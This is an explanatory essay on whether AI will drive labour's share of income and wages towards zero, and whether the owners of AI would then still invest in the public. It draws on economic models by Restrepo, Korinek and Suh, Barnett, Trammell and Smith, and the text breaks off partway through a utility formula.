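# Will AI Make Human Labour Economically Obsolete, and Would Its Owners Still Need the Public?

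## The two-step argument and the economics it rests on

Artificial intelligence (AI) may come to do nearly all the work that people now do for pay. Some economists and writers on AI governance draw a political conclusion from this prospect in two steps. First, they argue, once AI can do most jobs as well as people and more cheaply, most people's labour will lose much of its economic value. Second, the firms and states that own the AI will then have less reason to pay, educate, consult or protect the public, because they will no longer depend on its work.

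Either step can be wrong even if the other is right. A country might lose most of its jobs and still look after its people, much as many countries now look after pensioners who will never work again. And even if rulers neglect people they do not need, AI may never make people unneeded.

There are two opposing positions on each step. On the first, some expect machines to take over the work that matters for growth, with nearly all income going to whoever owns them. Others expect labour to keep its value, because some human work will stay scarce or because people will still want it done by other people. On the second step, pessimists expect owners to stop investing in the public, since they think firms and states did so mainly because they needed people. Their opponents expect elections, courts and welfare states to keep serving citizens who produce nothing for the market.

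### Four quantities in one small economy

"Workers will lose out" can mean at least four things. Employment could fall. Real wages could fall, meaning that workers' pay buys less. The labour share, which is the part of national income that goes to workers as wages, salaries and benefits, could shrink. Or workers could lose bargaining power, which is the ability to win concessions by withholding something the other side needs, such as work, taxes, votes or obedience. The rest of national income, after the labour share, is the capital share, which goes to the owners of capital (machines, buildings, chips, software and everything else productive besides labour).

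These can move in different directions, as a toy example shows. An economy of 100 workers and some machines makes only bread, 1,000 loaves a year. Each worker earns 7 loaves and the owners of the machines keep the other 300, so the labour share is 70%. The machines can't run without workers, so the owners would lose all 300 loaves in a general strike.

Now the owners install machines that run by themselves and bake 2,800 loaves a year. The 100 workers all keep their jobs, and each adds 12 loaves to the total and earns 12. Output is 4,000 loaves. The real wage has risen by 71%, but the labour share has fallen to 30%. The workers have no bargaining power left, because the owners would still get their 2,800 loaves if everyone went on strike.

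Small changes to the story make the four diverge in other ways. Suppose 60 workers keep their jobs at 20 loaves each and the other 40 earn nothing. The labour share is still 30%, and the average wage of those in work has nearly tripled. Or suppose all 100 still work for 12 loaves each, but ten of them run the power supply that every machine depends on. Those ten together earn 3% of national income, but they could halt the whole economy, so they could presumably demand much more than 12 loaves each.

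The same is true of taxes. A government funded by taxes on wages needs its people to work. Once the machine owners receive 2,800 of the 4,000 loaves, the government can fund itself by taxing them instead, and the workers have less to withhold from it. The second step of the argument therefore depends on bargaining power, and even good wage statistics cannot refute it on their own.

### Does more capital raise capital's share?

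The first step rests on standard theory about what sets pay. The marginal product of an input is the extra output from one more unit, with everything else held fixed. Where firms compete for workers, the wage tends towards labour's marginal product. If a worker adds 7 loaves and is paid 5, a rival employer will soon offer 6. The return on capital likewise tends towards capital's marginal product, which falls as capital accumulates if the number of people who can use it is limited. The economist Philip Trammell, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, gives the example of hammers: a third hammer adds little for someone with two hands.

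How fast a good's price falls as its supply grows decides who gains. Trammell imagines a small group who own all the oases in a desert. Each can earn more by digging another well. If they all dig until the desert is a swamp, they have far more water to sell, but the price has fallen so far that their combined income is lower than when they began, and the gains have gone to the people who drink the water. If people kept finding valuable new uses for water, the price would stay high and the owners would grow richer with every well.

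Economists call capital and labour gross complements in the first case, where more capital lowers capital's share of income, and gross substitutes in the second, where more capital raises it. The dividing line is a number called the elasticity of substitution, written σ. It measures by how many percent firms change their ratio of machines to workers when the relative price of the two changes by one percent. In the textbook model with a constant σ, the ratio of capital's share to labour's share moves in proportion to

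(K/L)^((σ − 1)/σ)

where K is the quantity of capital and L the quantity of labour. With σ below 1 the exponent is negative and capital's share shrinks as K grows. With σ above 1 it is positive and the share rises.

In the bread economy, with its original 1,000 loaves and 70% labour share, ten times as many machines would give these results:

| | At the start | Ten times the machines, σ = ½ | Ten times the machines, σ = 2 |
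|---|---|---|---|
| Output (loaves) | 1,000 | 1,370 | 2,718 |
| Income of workers | 700 | 1,314 | 1,154 |
| Income of owners | 300 | 56 | 1,564 |
| Wage per worker | 7 | 13.1 | 11.5 |
| Labour share | 70% | 96% | 42% |

The wage rises in both columns. In ordinary usage, two inputs are complements when more of one makes the other more valuable, and substitutes when it makes the other less valuable, so machines and workers are complements in both columns. "Gross" refers only to what happens to the shares. In this model, adding machines never lowers wages. Wages fall only if something else changes, such as a new kind of machine taking over work people used to do.

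Thomas Piketty, in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century*, argued that capital and labour have been gross substitutes for centuries. Trammell takes the more common view that they have been gross complements. He cites a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found low substitutability to be a robust result, at least for the United States. He also notes that capital's share in developed countries has stayed between about 20% and 40%. But he expects AI and robotics to make capital and labour gross substitutes. If machines can do every job, including building and running other machines, a shortage of workers no longer makes additional machines less useful, and capital's share can rise towards 100%.

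The evidence about the past is fairly strong, but it comes from machines that needed operators, so it is limited evidence about machines that do not. Even in Trammell's account, labour's share could rise if people remain necessary for at least some important goods and services, because very productive AI would increase demand for their work. Much of the dispute over the first step is about whether any such work will remain.

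### From Ricardo to AGI

Economists have argued about this for two centuries. The English economist David Ricardo, in *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, at first supported the view that labour-saving machinery benefits every class, since the capital it frees would hire the same workers elsewhere. He withdrew that view as far as workers are concerned in the chapter "On Machinery", which *Ricardo on machinery* (Freni and Salvadori, 2019) traces to the book's third edition (1821).

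Ricardo's example is a capitalist with £20,000, of which £7,000 is in buildings and tools and £13,000 goes on wages. In a normal year his men produce food and necessaries worth £15,000. He consumes £2,000 as profit and has £13,000 left for the next year's wages. One year he has half the men build a machine, so he ends the year with a machine worth £7,500 and only £7,500 of food and necessaries. He takes his usual £2,000, which leaves £5,500 for wages. His capital is still £20,000 and his profit is no lower, but he can now employ fewer than half as many people. Ricardo concluded that workers who feared machinery were not simply prejudiced or mistaken.

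Ricardo's mechanism differs slightly from the modern one, because his workers lose their jobs when the capital that paid their wages is turned into a machine, whether or not the machine does their tasks. His example of a farmer who profits by feeding horses instead of fifty men is closer to the present worry. He thought the damage would usually be limited, because inventions come gradually and cheaper goods let owners save more, which they then use to hire people again. He opposed discouraging machinery because capital would go abroad and take all its demand for labour with it, whereas capital kept at home must employ somebody, since "machinery cannot be worked without the assistance of men".

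John Maynard Keynes popularised the phrase "technological unemployment" in his 1930 essay "Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren", using it for the joblessness that results when people find ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it. He thought it would be temporary. He expected people in the advanced countries to be four to eight times better off within a century, perhaps working fifteen hours a week, and he worried more about how they would fill their time than about who would own the machines.

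The recent version of the argument drops Ricardo's assumption that machines need people. It assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all or nearly all the economically valuable work that people do. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy with AGI in which wages stay above zero while labour's share of income falls to zero. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call the second step the "intelligence curse", in which owners of labour-replacing AI lose the incentive to invest in people.

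### How close AI is in late 2026

AGI does not yet exist, but one test gives a fair idea of how quickly AI is taking on whole pieces of paid work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 freelance projects, including product designs, animations, architectural plans and data analyses. Most were bought from the freelancers who had done the work. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent gets the same brief and files as the professional, and human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects.

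The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* put the figure at 15.8% by mid-2026, for Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. Its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, reached 41.3% in November 2026. The benchmark table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* puts the next best model, Claude Opus 5.5, at 21.3%, so only one model has made the latest jump.

Some of the rise between 2025 and mid-2026 came from a better setup for the models. The Center for AI Safety gave them a full desktop with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a second AI agent to criticise drafts. That seems fair, since an employer would do the same. The center also gave Fable 5 a budget of $150 per project, while the median project had cost $200 when a human did it, so the savings at that point were not always large.

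Mazeika and colleagues excluded physical work and projects that require dealing with other people from the index, which covers 23 of the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a large freelance marketplace. Jobs also involve more than completing projects with clear briefs. A score of 41.3% therefore does not mean that AI can do 41% of jobs, or even 41% of remote ones. The Center for AI Safety found that the models were no less successful on projects that took humans longer. They still could not transcribe music, which a skilled person can do quickly, but they took minutes to do some digital art and coding that would take a person hours.

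Forecasts have moved quickly too. On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, brought its dates forward. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Roughly, this is an AI that a company would give up all its human researchers to keep, even if it could hire the best in the world. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

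The forecasters' main evidence was a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the forecasters' model had put the chance of so large an effect by November below 4%. That is a reason to take the news seriously, but also to treat the new dates with some caution, because they depend heavily on one report and on a model that had just been badly wrong.

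Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, is a little more conservative. He gives the superhuman researcher a somewhat under 50% chance of arriving in 2027, though he would be surprised if, without a slowdown, nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. All these dates are for when the AI exists, and employers would still need time to put it to work. The dates also concern work done at a computer. To replace nurses, plumbers and farm workers, AI would need capable robots.

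## The case that labour's share of income will shrink towards zero

If AI and robots can do every job, labour's share of income will probably become very small, because machines can multiply much faster than people and the income from machines goes to their owners. Trammell, in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), compares workers in such a world to Italians today, who may be as productive as anyone else but earn far less in total than the rest of the world because they are so outnumbered. He says every standard model of automation and growth has labour's share falling towards zero once automation is advanced enough. He thinks people's liking for things made or performed by other people would slow the fall but probably not reverse it.

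Workers need not become poor as labour's share of income shrinks. Italians, for example, receive a small share of the world's income, but they earn more than they would if they were the only people on Earth. Economists who model full automation disagree much more about wages than about labour's share.

### Why the future might differ from the past

Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel argue that labour kept its share in the past because nobody could produce much without it. One of their reasons is that most inventions have saved labour rather than capital. Suppose a firm has 100 workers and 1,000 robots, and each robot does the same job as well as a worker. Making the robots 1% more efficient would be worth ten times as much to the firm as making the workers 1% more efficient, so inventors would concentrate on the robots. In practice, inventors have mostly tried to get more out of each worker, which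 suggests that firms were short of workers.

Another reason is that growth in the richest countries has been roughly steady for centuries. If machines could build more machines with little human help, each improvement in technology would make them multiply faster, and the growth rate would keep rising.

Trammell and Patel use "full automation" for a world in which capital is abundant and machines can make every good and service, or at least a close substitute for it. People might still work, perhaps for high wages. The definition could be met even if AI never replaced concert pianists, for instance, as long as it offered things that people were content to spend their money on instead.

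They also argue that somebody will eventually build the necessary machines. If the economy keeps growing and labour keeps a fixed share of it, wages must rise without limit, and so must the reward for replacing a worker. At some point that reward exceeds the cost. The argument is persuasive as long as a worker can be replaced at some price, which is also the starting assumption of Restrepo's model.

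### The two premises of Restrepo's model

Restrepo first assumes that AI could do every kind of work as well as a person, given some finite amount of compute (the computing capacity used to run AI), though that amount may be so large that nobody would use it. For physical work, he counts energy as part of compute and assumes that AI can control whatever machinery it needs. He also applies the premise to care. He doubts that many patients who might prefer a human therapist would insist on one if the alternative were an AI that matched the best therapists in the world, never got tired and was available at any hour.

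His second premise is that total compute grows without limit. It rose from about 10^15 operations per second in 1980 to 10^18 in 2007. He puts it at 10^21 today, though that figure comes from an early 2023 estimate and is surely too low. He also cites an estimate that it could eventually reach 10^54. Compute cannot grow for ever in a finite universe, but it only has to become large enough for his results to hold.

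Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, a published response to Restrepo, are less sure that computing power will keep growing. Microprocessor performance improved by 52% a year between 1994 and 2003, but by only 4% a year between 2015 and 2018. The chips that run AI have kept improving for longer, but they face the same physical limits. Better algorithms, however, made language models about 22,000 times more compute-efficient between 2014 and 2023. In Restrepo's model, an algorithm that halves the compute needed for every task lowers labour's share by the same amount as doubling compute. Slower progress in chips could therefore delay his result by decades, but only if progress in algorithms slowed too.

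### Why AI takes over all bottleneck work

Restrepo divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work is essential to continued growth, in the sense that output cannot grow without limit unless the amount of this work, or the value of one more unit of it, does too. His examples include producing food and energy, advancing science, and defending the country. Supplementary work is valuable, but the economy can keep growing while the amount of it stays fixed and its price stays below some limit. He suggests arts and crafts, hospitality, customer support and the work of judges as examples, and concedes that academic economics may be another.

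He concludes that AI will eventually do all the bottleneck work. Comparative advantage (being the producer who gives up least of other things to make a good) would not reserve any of it for people. Suppose AI produces all the energy and people grow all the food. If compute increases a hundredfold, so does energy, but the farmers can grow little more than before. An extra meal is then worth far more than an extra unit of energy, so anyone who moves some compute from energy to farming will make a large profit, and sooner or later somebody will. People can carry on farming, but they will no longer be the only source of food.

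The price of supplementary work may never rise far enough to make automating it worthwhile, so people may keep doing some of it permanently. But this is bad for pay, because the only jobs that stay exclusively human are those in which a shortage of workers does not raise wages much.

Thompson and colleagues doubt that compute could ever replace athletes, since spectators pay to see human struggle. But they show that output can still grow without limit as long as AI can do enough tasks to sustain growth, even if only people do the rest.

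### What sets the wage

Before AGI, machines and workers make each other more productive. Once AI can do all the bottleneck work, their contributions simply add up. Leaving aside the work that only people do, Restrepo's formula for output is

Y = A(Q + H)

where Q is the economy's compute, H is the amount of compute it would take to replace all the workers, and A is the output from one unit of compute. A worker whom it would take 12 units of compute to replace adds exactly as much as 12 more units of compute would. The formula also assumes constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling all the inputs doubles output.

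The bread economy with self-running machines already worked like this. Say that one unit of compute bakes one loaf a year and that it takes 12 units to replace a worker. With 100 workers, the economy then develops as follows:

| Compute | Output (loaves) | Wage per worker | Labour share | Output lost if half the workers quit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,800 | 4,000 | 12 | 30% | 15% |
| 28,000 | 29,200 | 12 | 4% | 2% |
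| 280,000 | 281,200 | 12 | 0.4% | 0.2% |

Competition between employers keeps the wage from falling below 12 loaves, and the wage cannot rise higher because an employer who had to pay 13 would rent 12 units of compute instead. Workers earn the most from whichever of their tasks would take the most compute to replace. If a nurse's paperwork would take 5 units and her work with frightened children would take 50, she will spend her time with the children and earn the value of 50 units. People in supplementary jobs that haven't been automated earn less than the cost of replacing them, since otherwise employers would save money by replacing them.

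In this model, a worker's wage falls when AI improves faster at that worker's best task than at everything else. Greater efficiency alone does not lower wages, because if every task needed half as much compute, each unit of compute would also produce twice as much, and the two effects would cancel out.

In the table, only compute grows and the wage stands still. Restrepo also considers an economy in which AI does the scientific research, so technology improves as compute grows and multiplies output. Wages then rise with technology, but output grows faster because it also gains from the extra compute, so labour's share still goes to zero.

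Restrepo's title comes from the table's last column. He writes that the economy would collapse if half of all workers stopped working today, but that in a world with AGI "we would not be missed".

### How quickly the share could fall

The formula puts a ceiling on labour's share of income:

labour share ≤ H / (Q + H)

The size of H is very uncertain, but Restrepo uses estimates of the human brain's computing power as a guide. At 10^17 operations per second per brain, which is towards the upper end of his range, eight billion people have a combined 8 × 10^26. If total compute is 10^21, it equals only about 10,000 brains, and the ceiling is practically 100%. The ceiling falls to 50% when compute reaches 8 × 10^26, and to about 1% when compute is a hundred times greater still.

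The dates depend on how fast compute grows. If it doubled every year from early 2023, the ceiling on labour's share would reach 50% in about 2042 and 1% in about 2049. At the average pace of 1980 to 2007, when compute doubled roughly every 2.7 years, the dates would be about 2076 and 2094. Restrepo's estimates of the brain's computing power run from 10^15 to 10^18. With yearly doubling, the lowest estimate would make both dates about seven years earlier, and the highest about three years later.

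These dates are very rough. The ceiling only applies once AI can do all the bottleneck work, so the figure for today can't be used to estimate today's labour share. The brain may also be a poor guide to H, which depends on how much compute it takes to do the hardest thing each worker can do. Software might need far less or far more compute than a brain.

The political part of the argument may not depend much on whether labour's share ever gets close to zero. According to Forethought's essay, the consequences would be much the same if the share settled below 5%, or if it stayed higher only because a few star entertainers earned enormous sums.

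### Would wages fall too?

Restrepo argues that workers as a group cannot lose in his model. If a representative 1% of workers moved to a zone without AGI and worked as they did before, they would produce 1% of what the whole workforce used to produce. The economy outside would lose what they had been adding, which in a competitive market equals their wages. If their wages had fallen below the pre-AGI level, the move would increase total output. But a competitive market already gets as much output as it can from its resources, so no such move can increase it. Total wages must therefore be at least as high as they were before AGI.

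Individual workers can still lose, because the argument is only about the total. Another weakness is that the old economy in the proof has no compute, which is the only kind of capital in the model. The workers in the zone therefore have no machines, and the proof guarantees only the wage that people could earn without them. In the original bread economy, each worker earned 7 loaves using machines that belonged to somebody else. If the same worker could bake only 2 loaves without them, the guarantee is 2 loaves. Thompson and colleagues similarly think it unclear whether workers would gain from a move to full automation, compared with today's partly automated economy.

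In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) model an economy that already has plenty of capital and in which wages can collapse. They rank tasks by difficulty and assume that machines can do everything below a threshold, which rises over time. As long as there are many tasks that only people can do, workers are scarce and earn more than a unit of capital does. When few such tasks are left, there are too many workers for them, so some go back to tasks that machines also do, and the wage falls to what a unit of capital earns.

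With the values Korinek and Suh use for today's economy, the wage falls by almost two thirds, from about 1.4 units to 0.5. The final wage is exactly what workers would earn in their model if no machine could do anything. Restrepo's guarantee therefore holds in this model too, but today's wages are well above the guaranteed level.

The exact size of the fall deserves little weight, because it depends on Korinek and Suh's assumption that one worker and one unit of capital are equally good at every automated task. If it took three units of capital to match a worker, the final wage would be three times as high.

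The fall in wages can come late in automation, which is more worrying. In one example with ten units of capital per worker, wages rise faster and faster until machines can do about 80% of tasks, then drop by about 85% before machines can do 91%. If the real economy is anything like this, decades of rising wages are weak evidence that wages will go on rising.

### How the speed of automation matters

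Korinek and Suh describe the outcome as a race between automation and the accumulation of capital. Automation pushes workers into fewer and fewer tasks, which lowers wages. But it also makes investment more profitable, and the extra capital makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. If there are always some tasks left that machines cannot do, the result depends on the speed of automation. Their formulas and parameter values give these long-run results:

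| Share of the remaining human tasks automated each year | Wage growth per year | Labour share |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 57% |
| 5% | 10% | 29% |
| 15% | 6% | falls to zero |
| 20% | none, after a collapse | falls to zero |

(The paper has labour's share going to one and not to zero in the 15% case. That must be a slip, since output there grows by 18% a year and wages by only 6%.)

Up to a point, faster automation makes wages grow faster even as it lowers labour's share of income. Wages grow fastest when machines take over 9% of the remaining tasks each year, and they collapse if the rate stays above 18%. These thresholds are high because the formulas assume that people save and invest more than half of everything they produce. If people saved less, slower automation would be enough to bring wages down.

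If machines can eventually do every task, wages collapse however much people save. In Korinek and Suh's simulations, wages rise slightly and then collapse before the process is complete if full automation takes 20 years. If it takes five years, they collapse after about three. In another simulation, AI takes over a large share of tasks within a few years, but a long tail of harder ones remains. Wages collapse there too, but by about the ninth year enough new capital has built up to make workers scarce again, and wages start to recover.

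Restrepo also distinguishes a smooth transition to AGI from a jagged one. The transition is smooth when AI can already do a job but there is not yet enough compute to make using it worthwhile. For example, a worker might have three tasks. When compute becomes cheap enough for AI to take over the easiest one, the worker's wage slips for a while as people with the same skill move to the other two, then rises again until AI starts on the next task. Once AI starts on the last task, these workers have no other task to move to, and their wage follows the cost of the compute that could replace them. Total wages rise throughout the transition.

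The jagged path occurs when compute is plentiful but firms lack a method for automating a task. They experiment, and as soon as a method works they all adopt it, so employment in that task drops at once. Wages can jump up or down, but they always fall when AI learns the last of a worker's tasks. Until then, people whose work AI cannot yet do may earn very large premiums, because everyone else's output depends on them. Two workers on the same pay could therefore fare very differently for several years, depending on whose job turns out to be harder to automate.

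Restrepo expects some mixture of the two. The 2026 results on freelance projects fit that fairly well. AI was not always much cheaper than a human freelancer, so the price of compute still mattered. But a single new model then more than doubled the success rate, which is more like the jagged path.

### When land and energy are scarce

Restrepo's argument that total wages cannot fall also assumes that people and compute are the only scarce resources. Workers in a zone without AGI would also need land and energy, and they would have to outbid the AI economy for them. If they could not, they would produce less than before, and wages outside the zone could then fall below their old level. Restrepo thinks the damage would be limited, partly because AGI would help expand the supply of energy and usable land. He also shows that the sum of wages and income from land would not fall, though people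 who own no land could still lose income.

Korinek and Suh get a harsher result when they add a resource in fixed supply, which receives 10% of income, to their slowest scenario, in which machines never take over every task. Wages peak after about ten years. After 25 years, workers are no longer scarce and earn no more than capital does. However, this scenario has no technological progress apart from automation. When they let AI speed up research as well, wages and the returns to capital both benefit.

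Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, builds on the same idea. He treats AGI as an enormous increase in the number of workers, and starts with the period soon after it arrives. Companies can copy an AI as fast as they can make chips, whereas doubling the American railway network would take many years. The economy could therefore fill with AI workers long before it had the factories, roads and equipment for them to use. In his simple model, if labour receives 60% of income, ten times as many workers with no additional capital would cut wages by 60%.

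Barnett does not think this has to happen. AGI could also help people build infrastructure faster, and it could do research that makes every worker more productive. He finds it plausible that these effects would keep wages up for many years.

He is more pessimistic about the long run, because he expects technological progress to slow eventually. Even 1% growth in productivity a year would multiply it by about 10^129 over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress has slowed, the number of AIs can keep growing while land and energy cannot. Before the Industrial Revolution, growing populations pushed wages down to subsistence in much the same way. Subsistence was a floor then, because people who could not afford food died and the survivors' wages recovered. With AGI, the floor is the cost of running an AI, which could be much less than the cost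 of feeding a person.

Scarce land alone would take a long time to do this. Trammell and Patel estimate that around 5% of world income goes to natural resources. If that share stayed constant, in Barnett's model a hundredfold increase in both labour and capital would lower wages by about 21%, and a millionfold increase would halve them. Modest technological progress could offset this. Trammell and Patel expect the share to stay low for a long time, but to approach 100% if solar panels and robot factories ever fill the world.

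Barnett puts the chance that human wages fall below subsistence at about one in three by 2045 and two in three by 2125. These are guesses informed by the argument, not the output of a model. They allow for laws that protect human workers, for customers who prefer to deal with people, and for a period in which few would trust AI to govern or manage. Since land scarcity would lower wages so slowly, the figure for 2045 must depend mainly on AI workers multiplying faster than the equipment they need. It is hard to say how likely that is, because a large AI workforce would also be building the equipment.

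Barnett expects that people could still live comfortably on dividends, government welfare and charity. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) think that full automation will probably leave most people much better off even as their wages collapse. But Barnett also warns that people could lose their wealth through expropriation or violent revolution, and would then have no adequate wage to fall back on.

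## The case that people will keep well-paid work

Some economists accept that AI may one day do every task better than people but still think most people could have good jobs. AI might always have something more valuable to do, which would leave the rest of the work to people. People might also want certain things from other people, however good the machines are.

### Comparative advantage when AI is better at everything

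In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), the economics blogger Noah Smith imagines a venture capitalist who types faster than any secretary. He hires a secretary anyway, because typing would take time away from his deals. The secretary has a job only because the capitalist's time is limited. Compute is the equivalent limit for AI. AI needs compute to work and people don't, so while there is too little compute for everything, it makes sense to save it for the work where AI's lead over people is greatest.

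In Smith's main example, one unit of compute can produce $2,000 of engineering work or $1,000 of medical care an hour, while a human doctor produces $200 of medical care an hour. Suppose treating a patient is worth $200, so the AI treats five patients an hour and the doctor treats one. Suppose also that the doctor could produce only $20 of engineering work an hour. The AI is then 100 times as productive as the doctor in engineering and five times as productive in medicine.

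If compute is scarce, all of it goes into engineering, because moving a unit to the clinic would gain $1,000 and lose $2,000. People therefore treat the patients. If there are more patients than doctors, clinics will bid doctors' pay up to the full $200.

Now suppose compute grows. There are 100 doctors and 600 patients an hour, engineering can use only 100 units of compute, and anything else the AI could do is worth $100 an hour per unit.

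| Units of compute | What the AI does | Hourly rent for a unit of compute | Cost of replacing a doctor for an hour | Doctor's hourly wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | Engineering | $2,000 | $400 | $200 |
| 150 | Engineering and 250 patients | $1,000 | $200 | $200 |
| 300 | Engineering, 500 patients and some $100 work | $100 | $20 | $20 |

With 300 units there is enough AI for every patient, and nobody will pay a doctor more than $20 for what $20 of compute can do. The doctors still have a comparative advantage in medicine and all keep their jobs, but they earn a tenth of what they did.

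They may not be much poorer, though. A treatment now costs $20, and an hour of AI engineering costs $100 instead of $2,000. A doctor's hourly wage therefore still buys one treatment, and twice as much engineering as before. She loses only when she buys things AI has not made cheaper, such as a house on scarce land. This is also why total wages cannot fall in Restrepo's model, where people and compute are the only scarce resources.

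### Does abundant compute end the argument?

Smith thinks no amount of compute would. The more AI produces, the richer society becomes and the more it will pay for AI's best uses, so the cost of diverting AI to anything else keeps rising. In the example, engineering would have to keep absorbing new compute at $2,000 a unit.

That could happen, and there are some signs of it. In June 2026, Trammell and the economist Alex Imas discussed with Patel how the rent on an H100, one of Nvidia's AI chips, was higher than three years earlier, even though newer chips were much better and the world had far more compute. The longer record gives Smith less support. The price of computing has long fallen steadily, a trend known as Moore's law. Trammell's pessimistic reading is that the value of a computation halved every 18 months because people ran out of good uses for it so fast.

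Even expensive compute might not protect the doctor's wage. A richer society may want more medicine as well as more engineering, in which case some of the new compute will go into medicine. Restrepo points out that Ricardo's theory of trade never required both countries to specialise. In the original example of two countries and two goods, at least one country specialises, but if the other is large enough, it makes both goods and sets their relative price.

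The AI is already a large enough partner in the table's middle row, where it works in both jobs. From that point, a doctor can earn only what it costs to replace her, and more demand helps her only if it raises the rent on compute. Better software could also cut her wage without any new chips. If the AI learned to treat 50 patients an hour, the cost of replacing her would fall by 90% at any given rent.

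In a 2026 repost of *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, Smith clarified that he only meant that people might always have plentiful, high-paying jobs. He says one way this could happen is through limits that apply to AI but not to people, such as limits on compute or restrictions on the energy and land that data centres can use. He now presents the post as a case for some such restrictions.

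In 2024 he thought the cost of making chips might limit compute enough for people to keep well-paid work. Under Rock's law, a rule of thumb, the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. Energy prices have changed little over time, so compute must be limited by something other than energy, something people do not need in order to live. If energy became the main limit, people and AI would compete for it directly.

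Markets can leave people badly off in that kind of competition. Smith cites agribusiness, which takes most of the Colorado River's water and sometimes leaves households short, and cash crops in India, which probably worsened a famine that killed millions in the late 1800s. He expects governments to step in before AI's owners could outbid everyone else for food and power. Steve Newman, in *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, replies that Smith has moved from an economic argument that people will find work to a political one that nobody will let them starve.

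Newman seems right about this, and it weakens Smith's case considerably. That case now depends on governments protecting people whose work they do not need. If the second step of the wider argument is right, governments will have less reason to do so.

### Why AI may take the job anyway

The doctors in the example are slower than the AI but just as good. Newman thinks real workers would also do worse work and waste valuable inputs. Few people would choose a human surgeon if an AI had a higher success rate, and a delivery firm would not want to risk its van on a less safe human driver. Smith could answer that AI surgery will be too expensive while compute is scarce. But once it is cheap, a human surgeon whose patients die more often might not be able to charge even the $20.

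Newman also thinks that for many jobs, explaining the task to a person would take longer than having an AI do it. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) makes a related point formally. It models a job as a series of steps, and it can be most efficient to give AI a step at which a person has the comparative advantage, however wide that advantage is, because AI also does the steps on either side. Suppose a person could do the middle step of a job in two minutes and the AI needs ten, but passing work between them takes ten minutes each way. Using the person would take 22 minutes, so it is faster to have the AI do the step.

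In the conversation with Patel, Trammell notes that a similar effect now protects people's jobs. If AI does nine tenths of a job slightly badly, it can spoil the whole product, so employers may prefer to give the whole job to a human. Later, the same logic could exclude people, because a firm whose AI systems work thousands of times faster than a person would not want to wait for someone to do the remaining tenth, even at a low wage.

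People might do better if they kept some advantage over AI. In the model in *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), people who are good at coordinating teams can earn more than an AI that far exceeds them in every field of work. In one of its simulations, with ten productive workers for every coordinator, the productive workers leave employment as AI improves. The coordinators move into teams of AIs and earn more than they could elsewhere, but their wages still fall.

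People may also keep an edge in physical work. Moving around and handling objects comes easily to people but may take far more compute to automate than mathematics does, an observation known as Moravec's paradox. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) adds this difference to Restrepo's model and finds that people could keep doing essential physical work for a long time, which would keep labour's share of income above zero. They would keep that work permanently only if compute stopped growing or if no amount of compute were enough to automate it.

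Comparative advantage determines who should do which work, but it does not guarantee that the work pays enough to live on. A person can have a comparative advantage in washing dishes and still earn too little to buy food. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* adds that people could stay employed while wages came under pressure, the path into careers collapsed and the owners of capital captured the gains.

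### Horses

In 1983 the economist Wassily Leontief asked whether machines could replace human workers as they had replaced horses (Edwards 2026). Brian Albrecht reports in *You are not a horse* (2026), from the newsletter Economic Forces, that the American horse population rose during eight decades of industrialisation, from 4.3 million in 1840 to 27.3 million in 1920. By 1960 only about 3 million farm horses and mules were left. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* attributes the fall to tractors and motor vehicles, which, unlike canals and railways, gradually improved until they could replace horses in effectively every productive role.

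Horses must have kept a comparative advantage in something even as machines replaced them, but this did not help them because their work was no longer worth what it cost to keep them. Smith thinks the expensive part was the city land for stables and the human time that horses took up, rather than food, which was getting cheaper.

Maxwell Tabarrok (2025), in *What About The Horses?*, gives several reasons to expect people to fare better against AI than horses did against engines. He is responding to Barnett, among others, whose model treats AI workers as perfect substitutes for human ones. Tabarrok thinks engines were close to perfect substitutes for horses because they were about 100 times better at everything a horse did. AI's lead over people, by contrast, varies enormously between tasks. Even workers with and without a degree are only partial substitutes for each other, with an elasticity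 of substitution just under 2.

He also points out that people, unlike horses, can use new technology. Food has become far cheaper, but farmers still make a living because a tractor lets each of them produce much more. People also own the AI, so they can choose to spend the income from it on things that other people make.

The claim about engines is doubtful. A horse can live on grass, produce more horses and find its own way home, and a tractor can do none of these things. To replace horses, engines only had to do nearly every job for less money, not be better by the same factor in every job. Wherever engines were slightly cheaper, manufacturers could build more of them, and AI is even easier to copy. Tabarrok accepts that more productive workers may earn less if the price of what they make falls faster. In his worst case, robots catch up with people while progress in AI's intelligence stalls,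 so robots replace many workers without making society much richer.

His point about spending is stronger. Horses owned nothing and had no influence on what people bought with the gains from engines. Wages could stay high even after machines can do everything if the owners of AI want a great deal from other people, but it is unclear whether the owners will.

### Goods that need a human maker

A human-intrinsic good is one whose value depends on a person having made or performed it, such as a live concert. In his essay for Forethought, Trammell shows that even a mild taste for such goods could give workers nearly all of national income. Suppose people's satisfaction is

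u = 10(1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L)

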